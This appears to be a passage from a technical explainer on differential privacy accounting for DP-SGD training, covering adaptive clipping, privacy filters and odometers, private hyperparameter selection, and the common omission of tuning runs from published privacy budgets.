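It is unclear how much this flexibility improves accuracy. Tran and colleagues say a fixed schedule for σ and q is often suboptimal, but their experiments measure privacy loss, not accuracy. In *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022) expected adaptive choices to help DP-SGD and noted that nobody had yet investigated this.

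### Measurements on raw data

Suppose the hospital's engineers set C to the largest gradient norm in each batch. One letter's gradient has norm 40, and all the others have norms below 5. Removing that letter lowers C from 40 to below 5, so anyone who sees C, or infers it from the size of the noise, knows whether the letter was in the batch. No finite ε bounds this leak, however much noise the engineers add to the gradients.

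Adaptive clipping avoids the problem by estimating the typical norm from a noisy count. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues published the method in 2021. For each record in the batch, the software adds +½ to a running total if the gradient's norm is at most C, and −½ if it is larger. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_b. Dividing the result by the expected batch size L and adding ½ gives an estimate b̃ of the fraction of gradients that C leaves unclipped. The software moves C towards a target fraction p:

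$$C \leftarrow C\,e^{-\eta_C(\tilde b - p)}$$

If the target is 50%, the estimate is 70% and the rate η_C is 0.2, C shrinks by about 4%.

The count uses private data, so it has a price. One record shifts the gradient sum by at most C and the count by ½. If the gradient noise has multiplier σ_g, an attacker who sees both noisy results is in the same position as one who sees a single Gaussian measurement with noise multiplier σ, where

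$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_g^2} + \frac{1}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

The engineers give σ to the accountant and use the slightly larger σ_g in training. With batches of 1,000 and σ_b = 50, the estimated fraction has a standard error of five percentage points, and keeping σ = 1 requires σ_g = 1.00005. With batches of 100 and σ_b = 5, the error is the same and σ_g rises to 1.005. One record can completely determine the largest norm but hardly affects the count, so counting uses little of the privacy budget.

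Scoring the model on public validation text is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss. If the validation text consists of other patients' letters, the scores still add no privacy loss for the training letters, but they leak information about the validation letters. If the engineers count how many of 2,000 validation letters the model predicts well and add noise with standard deviation 20 (one percentage point), each check is 0.05-GDP for those letters, and a hundred checks together are 0.5-GDP.

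With a split fixed in advance, the privacy losses from training and from the checks do not combine, because no letter is in both sets. If the engineers ran the same checks on training letters, each of those letters would incur both losses, and a run with μ = 1.31 would then have μ = √(1.31² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.40.

### When to stop

In the earlier example, a run has σ = 1, q = 0.01 and 10,000 planned steps, and the central limit formula gives ε ≈ 6.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the engineers stop after 2,500 steps because the model looks good enough, they can safely publish the budget for all 10,000 steps. The result is the same as if they had finished the run and discarded everything after step 2,500, which is post-processing.

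They might prefer to publish the budget for a run of 2,500 steps, which is about 2.7. That would be correct if they had stopped for an unrelated reason, such as a power cut, but it isn't justified if they stopped because of what they saw. For any fixed length, the privacy loss can exceed the stated bound with some small probability, and a stopping rule may happen to end the run in just those cases. With thousands of possible stopping points, these probabilities can add up to much more than δ.

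In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) studied an analyst who keeps asking questions until a noisy answer exceeds a threshold. Training until a noisy validation score passes a target has the same structure. Without a limit on the number of questions, no fixed ε applies, because the process may go on indefinitely. The paper introduced privacy odometers and privacy filters for such cases.

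A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget. Before each step, it combines the privacy parameters of the proposed step with those of all earlier steps, and allows the step only if the total stays within the budget. The engineers can stop at any time, and the original budget covers whatever they release.

A privacy odometer needs no budget in advance. After each step t it gives an upper bound U_t on the privacy loss L_t so far, and all of these bounds have to hold at once:

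$$\Pr[\text{there is a step } t \text{ with } L_t > U_t] \le \delta$$

Engineers who want to claim a smaller privacy loss because they stopped early can use an odometer. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, its bounds hold under any stopping rule, including one based on the model's accuracy. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) links odometers to ex-post privacy, in which the stated loss depends on the output. An odometer reading is therefore a different kind of claim from an ε fixed before training.

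If the loss is still falling at the planned end of 10,000 steps and the engineers add 5,000 more, the budget for 10,000 steps no longer covers the run. If they had set a ceiling of 15,000 steps beforehand, they could have stopped at any point up to it and published the budget for the full 15,000, roughly ε = 7.6. If they set no ceiling and extend the run whenever the results look promising, they need a privacy odometer.

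Odometers give looser bounds than filters because an odometer's bounds have to hold at every step. Rogers and colleagues proved that in some settings no odometer can match the best filter, though their own odometer is worse than ordinary composition by at most a factor of about √(log log n) for n records. Whitehouse and colleagues later found much tighter versions of both. For 1,000 computations, each with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, adding the ε's gives 10. At an overall δ of 10⁻⁵, their filter gives 1.57, and one of their odometers, tuned for this length, gives about 1.70. An odometer tuned to be tight at one length is looser at others. These odometers also require each computation's privacy loss to stay below its own bound with high probability, which is a slightly stronger condition than (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

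The privacy loss that actually occurs in a run is often much smaller than the worst-case total that filters normally track, but stopping when it reaches the budget isn't safe. If training continues until the loss exceeds ε, a long run may reach that point with a probability far greater than δ. Withholding the output that would exceed the limit doesn't solve this, because the decision to withhold it also reveals information.

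Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, likewise warned that natural-looking rules of this kind can fail. They also proved that a valid filter that uses realised outputs can sometimes permit arbitrarily more releases than any filter that uses only the analyst's choice of computations. In *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026), the same group constructed a valid filter that uses realised outputs, and in their simulations it allowed longer interactions than Rényi-based filters did. Choosing the filter's parameters remains difficult.

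### Filters for changing σ and q

The simplest valid filter adds up the ε's and δ's of the steps and stops the run before either total exceeds its limit. Rogers and colleagues proved that this works even when the analyst chooses each step's parameters from earlier outputs. They also showed that applying the sharper advanced composition theorem to the parameters actually used is not valid in general. Whitehouse and colleagues constructed a valid filter with nearly the same bound as advanced composition.

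For DP-SGD, engineers can do better with a Rényi filter, which Feldman and Zrnic introduced in 2021. They fix an order t and a limit ρ, and continue as long as the Rényi divergences of the steps add up to at most ρ. The proof of validity follows the quantity

$$\exp\big((t-1)(\text{privacy loss so far} - \text{Rényi cost so far})\big)$$

The exponentiated privacy loss, discounted by the Rényi divergence accumulated so far, starts at 1, and its expected value never rises, whatever settings the engineers choose next. The expected value is therefore still at most 1 when the run stops, even if the stopping point depends on past outputs. Since the filter keeps the sum of the steps' Rényi divergences within ρ, the final privacy loss satisfies the Rényi bound for ρ.

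Suppose the hospital uses order 5 and q = 0.01. One step with σ = 1 has a Rényi divergence of about 0.00047, so a limit of 4.69 on the total allows 10,000 such steps and converts to ε ≈ 7.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. After 4,000 steps, the engineers decide that the updates are too noisy to be useful with their current batches, so they want to take more steps that each use less of the budget. With σ = 2, the divergence per step is about 0.00007, and the remaining budget allows about 39,000 steps instead of 6,000 at σ = 1. They can make this choice after looking at the noisy gradients without changing the published ε.

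The GDP filter is simpler still. It continues as long as

$$\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + \cdots + \mu_t^2 \le \mu_B^2$$

where μ_B is the budget. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela proved it valid, as did Smith and Thakurta in separate work. For training on the whole dataset at every step, it loses nothing. With σ = 50, each step uses 0.0004 of the squared budget, so μ_B = 1 allows 2,500 steps. Engineers who switch to σ = 100 after 1,000 steps can run 6,000 more.

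The GDP filter is almost useless with sampling. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that the smallest valid μ for one sampled Gaussian step is 1/σ at any sampling rate above zero. This is the one-step version of the √T/σ lower limit for a whole sampled run. Both limits arise because sampling no longer helps at extremely low false positive rates.

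In the run with σ = 1 and q = 0.01, the central limit formula gives μ ≈ 1.31 after 10,000 steps. A GDP filter with the same budget would limit the sum of μ² to 1.31² ≈ 1.72. It would count each step as 1, with no reduction for subsampling, and so stop after the first step. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 gives μ = 1.63 per step, so a GDP filter with any budget near the model's published one would not allow even one step.

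### Why exact accounting fails

Numerical accountants keep the whole trade-off function and give tighter budgets than Rényi accounting, so it is natural to build a filter from them. Write f₁ ⊗ f₂ for the trade-off function of an attacker who sees the outputs of two steps. The natural filter composes the curves of the steps actually taken and continues as long as

$$f_1 \otimes f_2 \otimes \cdots \otimes f_t \ge f_B$$

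at every false positive rate, where f_B is the budget. The GDP filter is the special case in which all the curves are Gaussian.

In 2026, Tran et al. and Regehr et al. independently proved that the natural filter is invalid in general, because every step can pass its check while the whole run exceeds the budget.

The counterexample in Tran and colleagues' paper has three sampled Gaussian steps, with q = 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 1. The dataset contains either one record or none. If the record is present and sampled, it shifts the first output by 1.3. What happens next depends on that output:

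- If it is at most 0.65, the record's shifts in the next two steps are 0.1 and 10.
- If it is above 0.65, the shift is 2 in both steps.

In DP-SGD terms, the first step has a noise multiplier of about 0.77. The low branch then uses multipliers of 10 and 0.1, and the high branch uses 0.5 twice.

Neither continuation is more private at every false positive rate. A shift of 10 is unmistakable, so the low branch exposes the record whenever the third step samples it, which is about half the time, and otherwise reveals very little. The high branch gives weaker evidence more often. The detection rates calculated from these settings, at 1% false positives, are about 51% for the low branch's two steps and 30% for the high branch's. At 20% false positives, they are 61% and 69%, so the two trade-off functions cross.

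Tran and colleagues set the budget to the tightest trade-off curve that permits the first step followed by either continuation. The natural filter therefore lets both branches run to the end. But when the first output determines the branch, the true trade-off function falls below that curve, which violates the budget.

A simplified version with round numbers shows how. Suppose the record is equally likely to be in or out, and the first step gives a hint that is correct 60% of the time. If the record was in, continuation A proves it with probability 50%. In all other cases, continuation A shows nothing. Continuation B gives a second hint that is correct 75% of the time. The table lists how often the attacker's best final guess is correct.

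| First hint | Continuation A | Continuation B |
|---|---|---|
| "out" | 80% | 75% |
| "in" | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 75% | 75% |

If the first hint is "out", the attacker guesses "out" unless A proves otherwise. A's proof is never wrong, so it only corrects mistakes, reducing them from 40% to 20%. If the first hint is "in", A usually shows nothing, and the record is then only 57% likely to be out, so B's hint is more useful. Using A after "out" and B after "in" lets the attacker guess correctly 77.5% of the time, whereas always using A or always using B would allow only 75%. A filter that checks each path separately calculates 75% for both and permits both.

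A valid check would have to compose the first step with the lower envelope of every continuation the engineers might choose, including those they don't take. The accountant can't compute this from the steps taken. Measuring privacy loss with a single number avoids this problem because one continuation always has the largest loss, whatever the first output was.

The guarantee can fail even if the engineers intend no harm. A differential privacy claim has to hold for every rule they might use to choose the next step, and an ordinary rule for adjusting σ may take different branches for different outputs.

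### When the natural filter works

Both papers trace the failure to trade-off functions that cross. The natural filter is valid for every budget if all possible continuations can be ranked from most to least private, with no two of their trade-off functions crossing. Gaussian steps without sampling meet this condition because their trade-off functions depend only on μ and stay Gaussian when composed. Ranking the individual steps isn't enough, since Regehr and colleagues show that the natural filter is valid for two steps that satisfy pure ε-differential privacy (δ = 0) but not for three.

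The condition does allow engineers to adapt the stopping point of a DP-SGD run if σ and q stay fixed. The possible continuations then differ only in length, and a longer one is always less private, so the engineers can use a numerical accountant and stop at any time within the budget. If they also adapt σ, the curves can cross, as they do in the counterexample, where q is 0.5 throughout.

Regehr and colleagues found a gap in Tran and colleagues' proof that the natural filter must fail for some budget whenever the curves cross, though the gap did not affect the counterexample. Tran and colleagues have since acknowledged the problem and revised the theorem. It now requires one of the available steps to have a trade-off function whose slope changes continuously over some interval, which covers sampled Gaussian noise but generally not discrete noise. The theorem of Regehr and colleagues needs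 only a mild condition and also covers the discretised distributions that numerical accountants use.

They also proved a limit on how badly the natural filter can fail. If it enforces an (ε, δ) budget over k steps, the whole interaction is still (χ(ε + 1), χδ)-differentially private, with

$$\chi = O\big((\log k + \log(1 + 1/\varepsilon))\,\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

This growth is slow, but the bound is too loose to use for a published privacy budget. With k = 10,000, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the expression inside the O is about 110. If the unspecified constant were 1, the guarantee would be ε ≈ 330. Nobody knows whether the logarithmic factors are necessary, so the true loss may be far smaller. The theorem also assumes symmetric steps, meaning that swapping the two datasets leaves the trade-off function unchanged, but a sampled Gaussian step is not symmetric.

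### Residue filters and the central limit filter

Regehr and colleagues propose a different way to use exact curves. A residue filter keeps track of the budget that remains instead of the cost so far. After each step with trade-off function f, it replaces the current budget B with a new budget B′ that satisfies

$$B' \otimes f \ge B$$

Any sequence of such updates is safe, because any steps the engineers take within B′, combined with the step they have already taken, stay within B. The Rényi filter applies a similar rule to Rényi costs, and the GDP filter is a residue filter with Gaussian budgets.

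The GDP residue filter also keeps the budget Gaussian but deducts each step's privacy loss more accurately. If the current budget is μ and the next step has trade-off function f, the remaining budget is the largest μ′ for which G_μ′ ⊗ f ≥ G_μ. For a small step with pure ε-differential privacy, the ordinary GDP filter deducts about (π/2)ε² from the squared budget, while the residue filter deducts about ε². When the steps are small and the budget is large, this allows about 57% more steps, asymptotically as many as if all the steps had been fixed in advance.

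That improvement does not apply to sampled Gaussian steps. The record is in the batch with probability q, and then the remaining budget and the step together shift a normal distribution by √(μ′² + 1/σ²). In the far tail this shift again outweighs the factor q, so μ′² can be at most μ² − 1/σ², the same as the ordinary GDP filter leaves. A residue filter that benefits from sampling would need differently shaped budget curves. Regehr and colleagues expect such filters to be possible for private machine learning but have not constructed one.

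Tran and colleagues accept an approximation instead. They proved a central limit theorem for fully adaptive processes and used it to build a filter for sampled Gaussian steps. At low sampling rates it adds up

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q_t^2\left(e^{1/\sigma_t^2}-1\right)$$

over the steps and stops when the total reaches a limit B. The result is approximately √(2B)-GDP. With constant settings this is the central limit formula for a fixed run, but here the engineers may choose σ_t, q_t and the clipping norm from earlier outputs. In the limit of very low sampling rates, the filter gives a stronger guarantee than Rényi accounting.

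Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation is too optimistic at realistic sampling rates. In their simulated runs, a rule modelled on the AdaGrad optimiser set the noise and clipping from past outputs. The distribution of the privacy loss differed from the normal approximation by up to 0.0035 in probability at a sampling rate of q = 0.01, and by up to 0.0145 at q = 0.1. They tried only this rule and did not search for the worst one.

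An error of 0.0035 would matter little when estimating how many records an attacker can detect at a 10% false positive rate. But it is 350 times a δ of 10⁻⁵, so the approximation cannot support a budget stated at that δ. Engineers who want to change σ or q in response to a run's outputs must therefore still use Rényi filters and accept a larger ε, or more noise, than a fixed schedule would need.

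## Choosing among several private runs

Privacy filters let engineers change settings within a single run. In a hyperparameter search, engineers compare whole runs, and the privacy loss depends on whether they release all of the runs or only the best.

### Composition across runs

A second run counts as more steps on the same data. If each of k runs is μ-GDP, all of them together are √k·μ-GDP. The GDP filter extends this to cases where the engineers choose each run's settings and budget based on earlier results, as long as every run has a strictly valid μ and the squared μ values sum to no more than a limit fixed in advance.

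A sampled DP-SGD run has no useful μ in this strict sense. If the engineers fix σ, q and T for every run and vary only the learning rate and clipping norm, they can use a numerical accountant to treat thirty runs of 10,000 steps as one run of 300,000 steps. If they also want to change σ, q or T in response to results, they need a Rényi filter.

*Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) accounts for a grid search this way, including the scores, which it computes on the training data. With N settings and a total budget of μ, each run and each noisy score gets μ/√(2N). For ten settings and μ = 1, that is 0.22 each. If the score is the number of records the model classifies correctly, one record changes it by at most 1 for a given model, so noise with a standard deviation of 4.5 records is enough, which hardly matters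 with thousands of records. The effect on training is larger, because without sampling each run needs 4.5 times as much noise as a single run with the whole budget.

With this privacy budget, the engineers may publish all ten models and all ten scores. Most searches release only one model, so a smaller budget might be enough.

### A fixed number of runs

Liu and Talwar (2018) showed in *Private Selection from Private Candidates* that keeping the other runs secret does not necessarily reduce the privacy loss. If engineers run an ε-DP algorithm k times and release only the best result, the worst-case loss is still kε. Papernot and Steinke proved that no smaller bound holds for every algorithm.

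Suppose, for example, that each run gives either a high or a low score. The score is low with probability 2/3 if a certain letter is in the training data and 1/3 if it is not, so each run is ε-DP with ε = log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the engineers do ten runs and publish only the best score, that score is low only if all ten are low. This happens with probability 1.7% if the letter is in the data and 0.0017% if it is not, a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who sees a low score therefore learns as much as if the engineers had published all ten.

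Gaussian runs behave similarly. Suppose each run releases a score drawn from N(0,1) with the letter and N(1,1) without it, so each run is 1-GDP. The best of ten scores is below −0.6 with probability 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ with the letter and 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ without it. At δ = 10⁻⁶, this event alone means ε must be at least 15.5. Composing all ten runs gives ε = 19.4, so releasing only the best score could reduce ε by at most a fifth.

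### A random number of runs

The low score in the example reveals so much because everyone knows that ten runs had to fail. If there might have been only one run, a low score would be much less surprising. Liu and Talwar's algorithm makes the number of runs uncertain as follows.

1. Draw the number of runs, K, from a geometric distribution. This is the same as stopping after each run with probability γ, so the expected number of runs is 1/γ.
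2. For each run, pick a setting at random from a list and train an ε-DP model with it.
3. Score every model.
4. Release the model with the highest score, and keep K and the other runs secret.

With γ = 0.1, the engineers do ten runs on average. In the two-score example, the probability that the best score is low is 16.7% if the letter is in the data and 4.8% if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3.5, down from 1,024.

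Liu and Talwar proved that the algorithm is 3ε-DP whatever the expected number of runs. Consider one possible result y. Let p be the probability that a single run produces y, p₀ the probability that it produces something better, and p₁ = p₀ + p. Summing over all values of K gives

$$\Pr[\text{release } y] = \frac{\gamma\,p}{\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p_0\big)\big(\gamma+(1-\gamma)p_1\big)}$$

Adding or removing a record changes each of p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε. In the worst case, the numerator grows by that factor and both brackets shrink by it, for a total factor of e^(3ε).

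The proof requires the engineers to keep K secret. If they publish the number of runs in a paper, the fixed-number case applies again. They must also use whatever K they draw, even though with γ = 0.1 one search in ten consists of a single run. If they redraw whenever K is below five, a low score again requires at least five low runs, and the 3ε guarantee no longer holds.

The original result is weak for DP-SGD, which has a δ above zero. Under Liu and Talwar's extension to (ε, δ)-DP runs, the total δ is roughly √(2δ) times the maximum number of runs, where δ is the value for each run. With δ = 10⁻⁶ per run and a cap of 138 runs, the total is about 0.2, which is useless as a privacy guarantee.

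### The Rényi theorem

Papernot and Steinke solved this problem by tracking Rényi divergences. They also replaced the geometric distribution with a family of distributions, the truncated negative binomials, which has a second parameter r > −1 for its shape. The geometric distribution is the case r = 1. If a single run has Rényi divergence D_t at order t, the whole search has at most

$$D_t + (1+r)\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)D_s + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{s}\right] + \frac{\log \mathbb{E}[K]}{t-1}$$

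The first term is the privacy loss of the run that the engineers release. The bracket covers what the choice reveals about the other runs. The bound holds for any order s ≥ 1, so the accountant can try many orders and keep the smallest bound. A higher s raises the first part of the bracket and lowers the second. The last term accounts for an unlikely result having more chances to occur when there are more runs, up to E[K] times as many on average. It grows only with the logarithm of E[K], the expected number of runs.

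If each run is ε-DP with δ = 0, both orders can go to infinity. The two logarithmic terms then vanish, leaving (2 + r)ε. This is again 3ε for the geometric distribution and 2ε for the logarithmic distribution (r = 0).

Values of r below zero give less than 2ε, although Liu and Talwar had shown that no reasonably accurate selection method can do better than about 2ε. The two results are compatible because searches with negative r often fail. For example, r = −0.5 gives 1.5ε, but if one setting in ten is good, the chance that the search tries a good one never exceeds 32%, however small γ is, because K is still too likely to be very small.

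### A numerical comparison

Koskela, Redberg and Wang (2024), in *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection*, avoid the conversion loss of Rényi accounting by working directly with the curve δ(ε) of a single run. For a search with a total of δ, they first find ε̂, the ε of one run at the smaller value δ/E[K]. The cost of the search is then

$$\varepsilon = \hat\varepsilon + (1+r)\log\!\left(e^{\varepsilon_1}+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\delta(\varepsilon_1)\right)$$

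for any ε₁ ≥ 0 that the engineers like. As in the Rényi theorem, the first term is for the released run and the second is for the choice.

If each run is 1-GDP and the total δ is 10⁻⁶, one run alone has ε = 4.9. For a geometric search with ten expected runs, the released run has to meet δ = 10⁻⁷, which gives ε̂ = 5.35. The best ε₁ is 0.72, where δ(ε₁) = 0.184. The search then adds 2 log(2.06 + 9 × 0.184) = 2.62 to ε̂, for a total of ε ≈ 8.0. The table compares this with the alternatives.

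| Number of runs (expected number for selection) | Composition | Selection, Rényi theorem | Selection, full curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 96.7 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

Raising the expected number of runs from ten to a hundred adds only about 2 to ε. Composing even three runs gives ε ≈ 9.3, which is higher than the ε for a selection with ten expected runs.

Koskela and colleagues also give a convenient but very loose closed formula for Gaussian runs. It gives 18.5 for ten expected runs and 19.7 for a hundred, so anyone relying on it would conclude that selection hardly helps with ten runs.

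Cruder bounds have previously made composition look better than it is. Koskela and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Mohapatra and colleagues that composition often beat Liu and Talwar's method for a reasonable number of candidates. This is easy to reproduce here. Tripling the single-run ε at δ = 10⁻⁷ gives 16, and composition stays below that for up to seven runs. With the full curve, composition gives a lower ε only for one or two runs.

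For the hospital's thirty runs, composition gave an ε of about 15. A search that drew its number of runs from a geometric distribution with mean thirty would have given about 4.4 at the same δ. The engineers can't claim this figure afterwards, because they did not draw the number of runs at random.

In an image-classification setting using DP-SGD with σ = 21.1, q ≈ 0.33 and 250 steps, Koskela and colleagues could evaluate about three times as many models as with Rényi accounting, for the same privacy budget.

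Their bound also lets the engineers tune σ, as long as all candidates stay within a common limit. The bound uses only two points of the privacy curve, one for the released run and one for the choice, so each candidate may train until it would exceed the limit at either point. In their example with q = 0.01, candidates with σ = 2, 3 and 4 could train for about 4,000, 10,000 and 18,000 steps. The search then shows whether a short run with little noise or a long run with more noise works better.

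### How many runs a search needs

Comparing ten fixed runs with a random number of runs K that averages ten makes selection look better than it is, because K is often small. A fairer comparison is the privacy budget each method needs for the same chance of success. Suppose one setting in ten is good, and the engineers want a 90% chance that at least one run uses a good setting. The table gives new calculations from the two papers' formulas, and its last column again uses δ = 10⁻⁶.

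| Distribution of K | Expected runs needed | Cost if each run is ε-DP | ε if each run is 1-GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22 | 22ε | 32.6 |
| Poisson | 23 | grows with the number of runs | 14.3 |
| Geometric (r = 1) | 81 | 3ε | 10.0 |
| Negative binomial, r = 0.5 | 261 | 2.5ε | 10.0 |
| Logarithmic (r = 0) | 430 million | 2ε | 14.1 |

The factor of 2 is therefore unachievable in practice if the search has to be reliable. It is also undesirable for Gaussian runs, because 430 million runs require a tiny δ in the accounting for the released run, which raises ε by more than the lower multiple reduces it.

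Drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution takes hardly more runs than fixing it, because Poisson values stay close to the mean. Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of a handwritten-digit classifier 500 times with each distribution, and Poisson gave the best accuracy for a given privacy budget. They describe this as an easy search. In their theoretical comparison, a negative binomial with r = 0.5 did better when they required a very high chance of success.

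Talwar (2024) proved in *Privacy-Computation trade-offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection* that the extra computation is unavoidable. Without privacy, the failure probability falls exponentially with the number of runs. In the example above, reducing it from 10% to 1% raises the number of runs from 22 to 44. If the privacy loss must stay within a constant multiple of ε, the failure probability can fall only polynomially, and the same reduction raises the geometric search's expected number of runs from 81 to 891.

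As a compromise between the two, the engineers can carry out the 81-run search twice and keep the better result. This also fails only 1% of the time and takes 162 runs on average, but it uses a privacy budget of 6ε instead of 3ε. Talwar shows that combinations of selection and plain repetition come close to the best possible trade-off.

According to Talwar, Israel's Ministry of Health used Liu and Talwar's algorithm for its release of data on 2014 births, where a single candidate could involve training a generative network with DP-SGD.

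### Who pays for the scores

In all of these theorems, the score is part of each run's private output. As with checks during a run, the privacy loss from scoring affects the patients whose letters the engineers use for it.

Liu and Talwar make this precise for separate training and validation sets. If each run is ε₁-DP for the training set, and Laplace noise added to the validation accuracy makes each score ε₂-DP for the validation set, then the selection theorem applies to each set separately. After a geometric search, the guarantee is 3ε₁-DP for the training patients and 3ε₂-DP for the validation patients.

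With 2,000 validation letters and ε₂ = 0.1, the noise has a scale of half a percentage point, and the validation patients get a strong guarantee of ε = 0.3. However, the search tends to pick models whose noise was favourable. Among eighty scores, the largest noise value is typically around two percentage points, so the noise hides small differences between settings.

If the engineers use the exact validation accuracy, the training patients keep their full guarantee but the validation patients have none, because a single validation letter could change which of two models is selected. A published ε for the training data covers only that data, so a developer should state separately what protects the validation data.

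### Searches that learn from earlier runs

The selection theorems assume random search, in which each run's settings do not depend on the results of earlier runs. Engineers usually do use earlier results. If a learning rate of 0.1 diverges and 0.01 works, they try 0.02 next. Bayesian optimisation software does this more systematically, by fitting a model to all scores so far. Liu and Talwar left adaptive search as an open question, and Papernot and Steinke point out that it needs a separate analysis.

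The simplest remedy is composition, which allows any adaptive strategy but counts the full privacy loss of every run. A coarse-to-fine search allows some adaptation with a smaller total loss. The engineers run one geometric search over a wide range of learning rates, release the winner, and run a second over a narrow range around it. The search within each round is random, so the selection theorem applies to each round, and the two rounds compose. With ten expected 1-GDP runs per round, the total is at most ε = 16 at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 30 for composing twenty fully adaptive runs.

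Another approach lets every score influence the next setting, but only a little. Hua Wang and colleagues took it in DP-HyPO, a framework from 2023. The engineers may update the distribution from which they draw settings after every run, but the probability of each setting has to stay between c and C times its original value. A record can then change the output probability of a run by a factor of e^ε through the training and by a further C/c through the choice of setting. For runs with δ = 0, the argument behind the (2 + r)ε bound now gives

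$$(2+r)\left(\varepsilon+\log\frac{C}{c}\right)$$

When each run has ε = 1 and K is geometric, ordinary random search has a total ε of 3. The total rises to 7.2 if earlier scores may double or halve the probability of a setting. It is 3.6 if they may raise or lower that probability by only 10%, but the search is then hardly more focused than a random one. By this worst-case formula, adaptivity is worthwhile only if it saves very many runs or lets the engineers use much less noise in each.

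### Tuning the budget itself

Engineers often start from a required accuracy and want the smallest ε that achieves it. They could train with ε = 0.5 and double it until a model is accurate enough. If the task needs ε = 2.1, they stop at 4, and the runs use a total of 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.5. In the worst case, the total is four times the smallest sufficient budget. One factor of two comes from the failed runs, and the other from overshooting the ε the task needs.

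*Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for selecting among candidates with different budgets. The total privacy loss from releasing a model with budget ε_i is about 2ε_i, even if the search also ran and compared candidates with far larger budgets. With a fine grid of budgets, the engineers could release the model trained at ε = 2.1 with a total privacy loss of about 4.2. The selection score can combine the accuracy target with the budget, so that the most private model that meets the target ranks highest.

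Runs with large budgets can add nothing to the total privacy loss. Ghazi and colleagues explain this with an older and simpler method. It adds noise to a series of counts and stops at the first one above a noisy threshold. Suppose removing a record raises every count by 1. If the noise in the threshold is also higher by 1, every rejected count stays rejected. The total privacy loss therefore includes one term for the shift in the threshold and one for the noise in the accepted count. The rejected counts add nothing, however little noise they contain.

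The result is an ex-post guarantee, since the stated ε depends on which model wins. Formally, for each output o,

$$\Pr[M(D)=o] \le e^{\varepsilon(o)}\,\Pr[M(D')=o]$$

Before the search, the engineers can promise only the largest possible value of ε(o). If the largest budget in the grid is 8, this value is about 16, although ε(o) for the released model may turn out to be 4.2. An organisation that needs a fixed promise can set a total budget and deduct the actual privacy loss of each search until nothing is left. Ghazi and colleagues prove such a rule for a Rényi version of the guarantee, which also covers DP-SGD.

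### Stopping at the first acceptable model

If the engineers know in advance what score they need, they can stop as soon as a run reaches it. Liu and Talwar showed that this procedure is 2ε-DP if each run is ε-DP. The released model has the same distribution as a single run that reaches the target, so the probability of releasing y is the probability that one run produces y, divided by the probability that one run reaches the target. Only these two quantities depend on the data, instead of three. If one run in ten succeeds, the engineers need ten runs on average.

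The target must not come from the private data, and it must be realistic because the search never ends if no run can reach it. To prevent an endless search, the engineers can give up after each failed run with a small probability γ and cap the total number of runs, which slightly increases ε. For DP-SGD, the proven bound on δ also grows in proportion to 1/γ. With ε = 2 per run and γ = 0.01, the bound is about 18,000 times the δ of a single run, so each run needs a far smaller δ than the one the engineers want to publish.

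This method still draws its settings at random. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (Chaturvedi, Henzinger and Upadhyay, 2026) lets engineers choose each setting, and the standard it must meet, after seeing which earlier settings failed. The test repeats training for each setting and stops at the first one whose runs succeed often enough. The total ε does not depend on the number of settings or repetitions, and the guarantee has δ = 0 even if the individual runs have δ > 0.

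The engineers learn only whether each setting passed, not its score. To publish a model, they have to train once more with the accepted setting and count that run's privacy loss against the budget as well.

The test also distinguishes poorly between good and bad settings. Suppose each run has ε = 0.3, the whole test has ε = 3, and the engineers want to accept settings that succeed at least half the time. With a 10% chance of an error somewhere in the search and one natural choice of the remaining parameters, the test is guaranteed to reject the tenth setting only if that setting succeeds less than about 0.4% of the time. If it succeeds between 0.4% and 50% of the time, the test may accept or reject it. Chaturvedi and colleagues prove that a wide gap of this kind is unavoidable unless the individual runs are much more private than the total. The test also requires many repetitions. Their formula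 gives around thirty training runs for that one setting, not counting an unspecified constant, which may be acceptable for a small statistical model but hardly for a language model.

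## When the tuning runs are left out of the budget

Many developers use neither composition nor private selection. They tune with as many runs as they like and publish only the final run's ε. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the practice as still common and cites four examples, three of which share authors with that paper. Some papers disclose this. Wang and colleagues (October 2026) state that their ε of 2 covers the training of the final model but not the search for its learning rate, "following common practice".

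Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, reproduced 11 papers that claimed state-of-the-art results with DP-SGD on images, and marked only three as accounting for the hyperparameter search. Even that count may be too high, because one of the three is a 2022 image classification paper by De and colleagues, which both Xiang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues cite as an example of leaving the search out. The 11 papers are a hand-picked sample of vision research, so the proportion may be different for language models.

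Most of these experiments use public benchmark images, so leaving out the tuning runs exposes nobody. But it makes a given accuracy seem achievable with a smaller privacy budget than it needs. A hospital that wants the same accuracy on its own letters also has to search for good settings, and it must either count that search in its budget or tune on other data. Bao and Bindschaedler expect that counting the search would lower the accuracy papers report.

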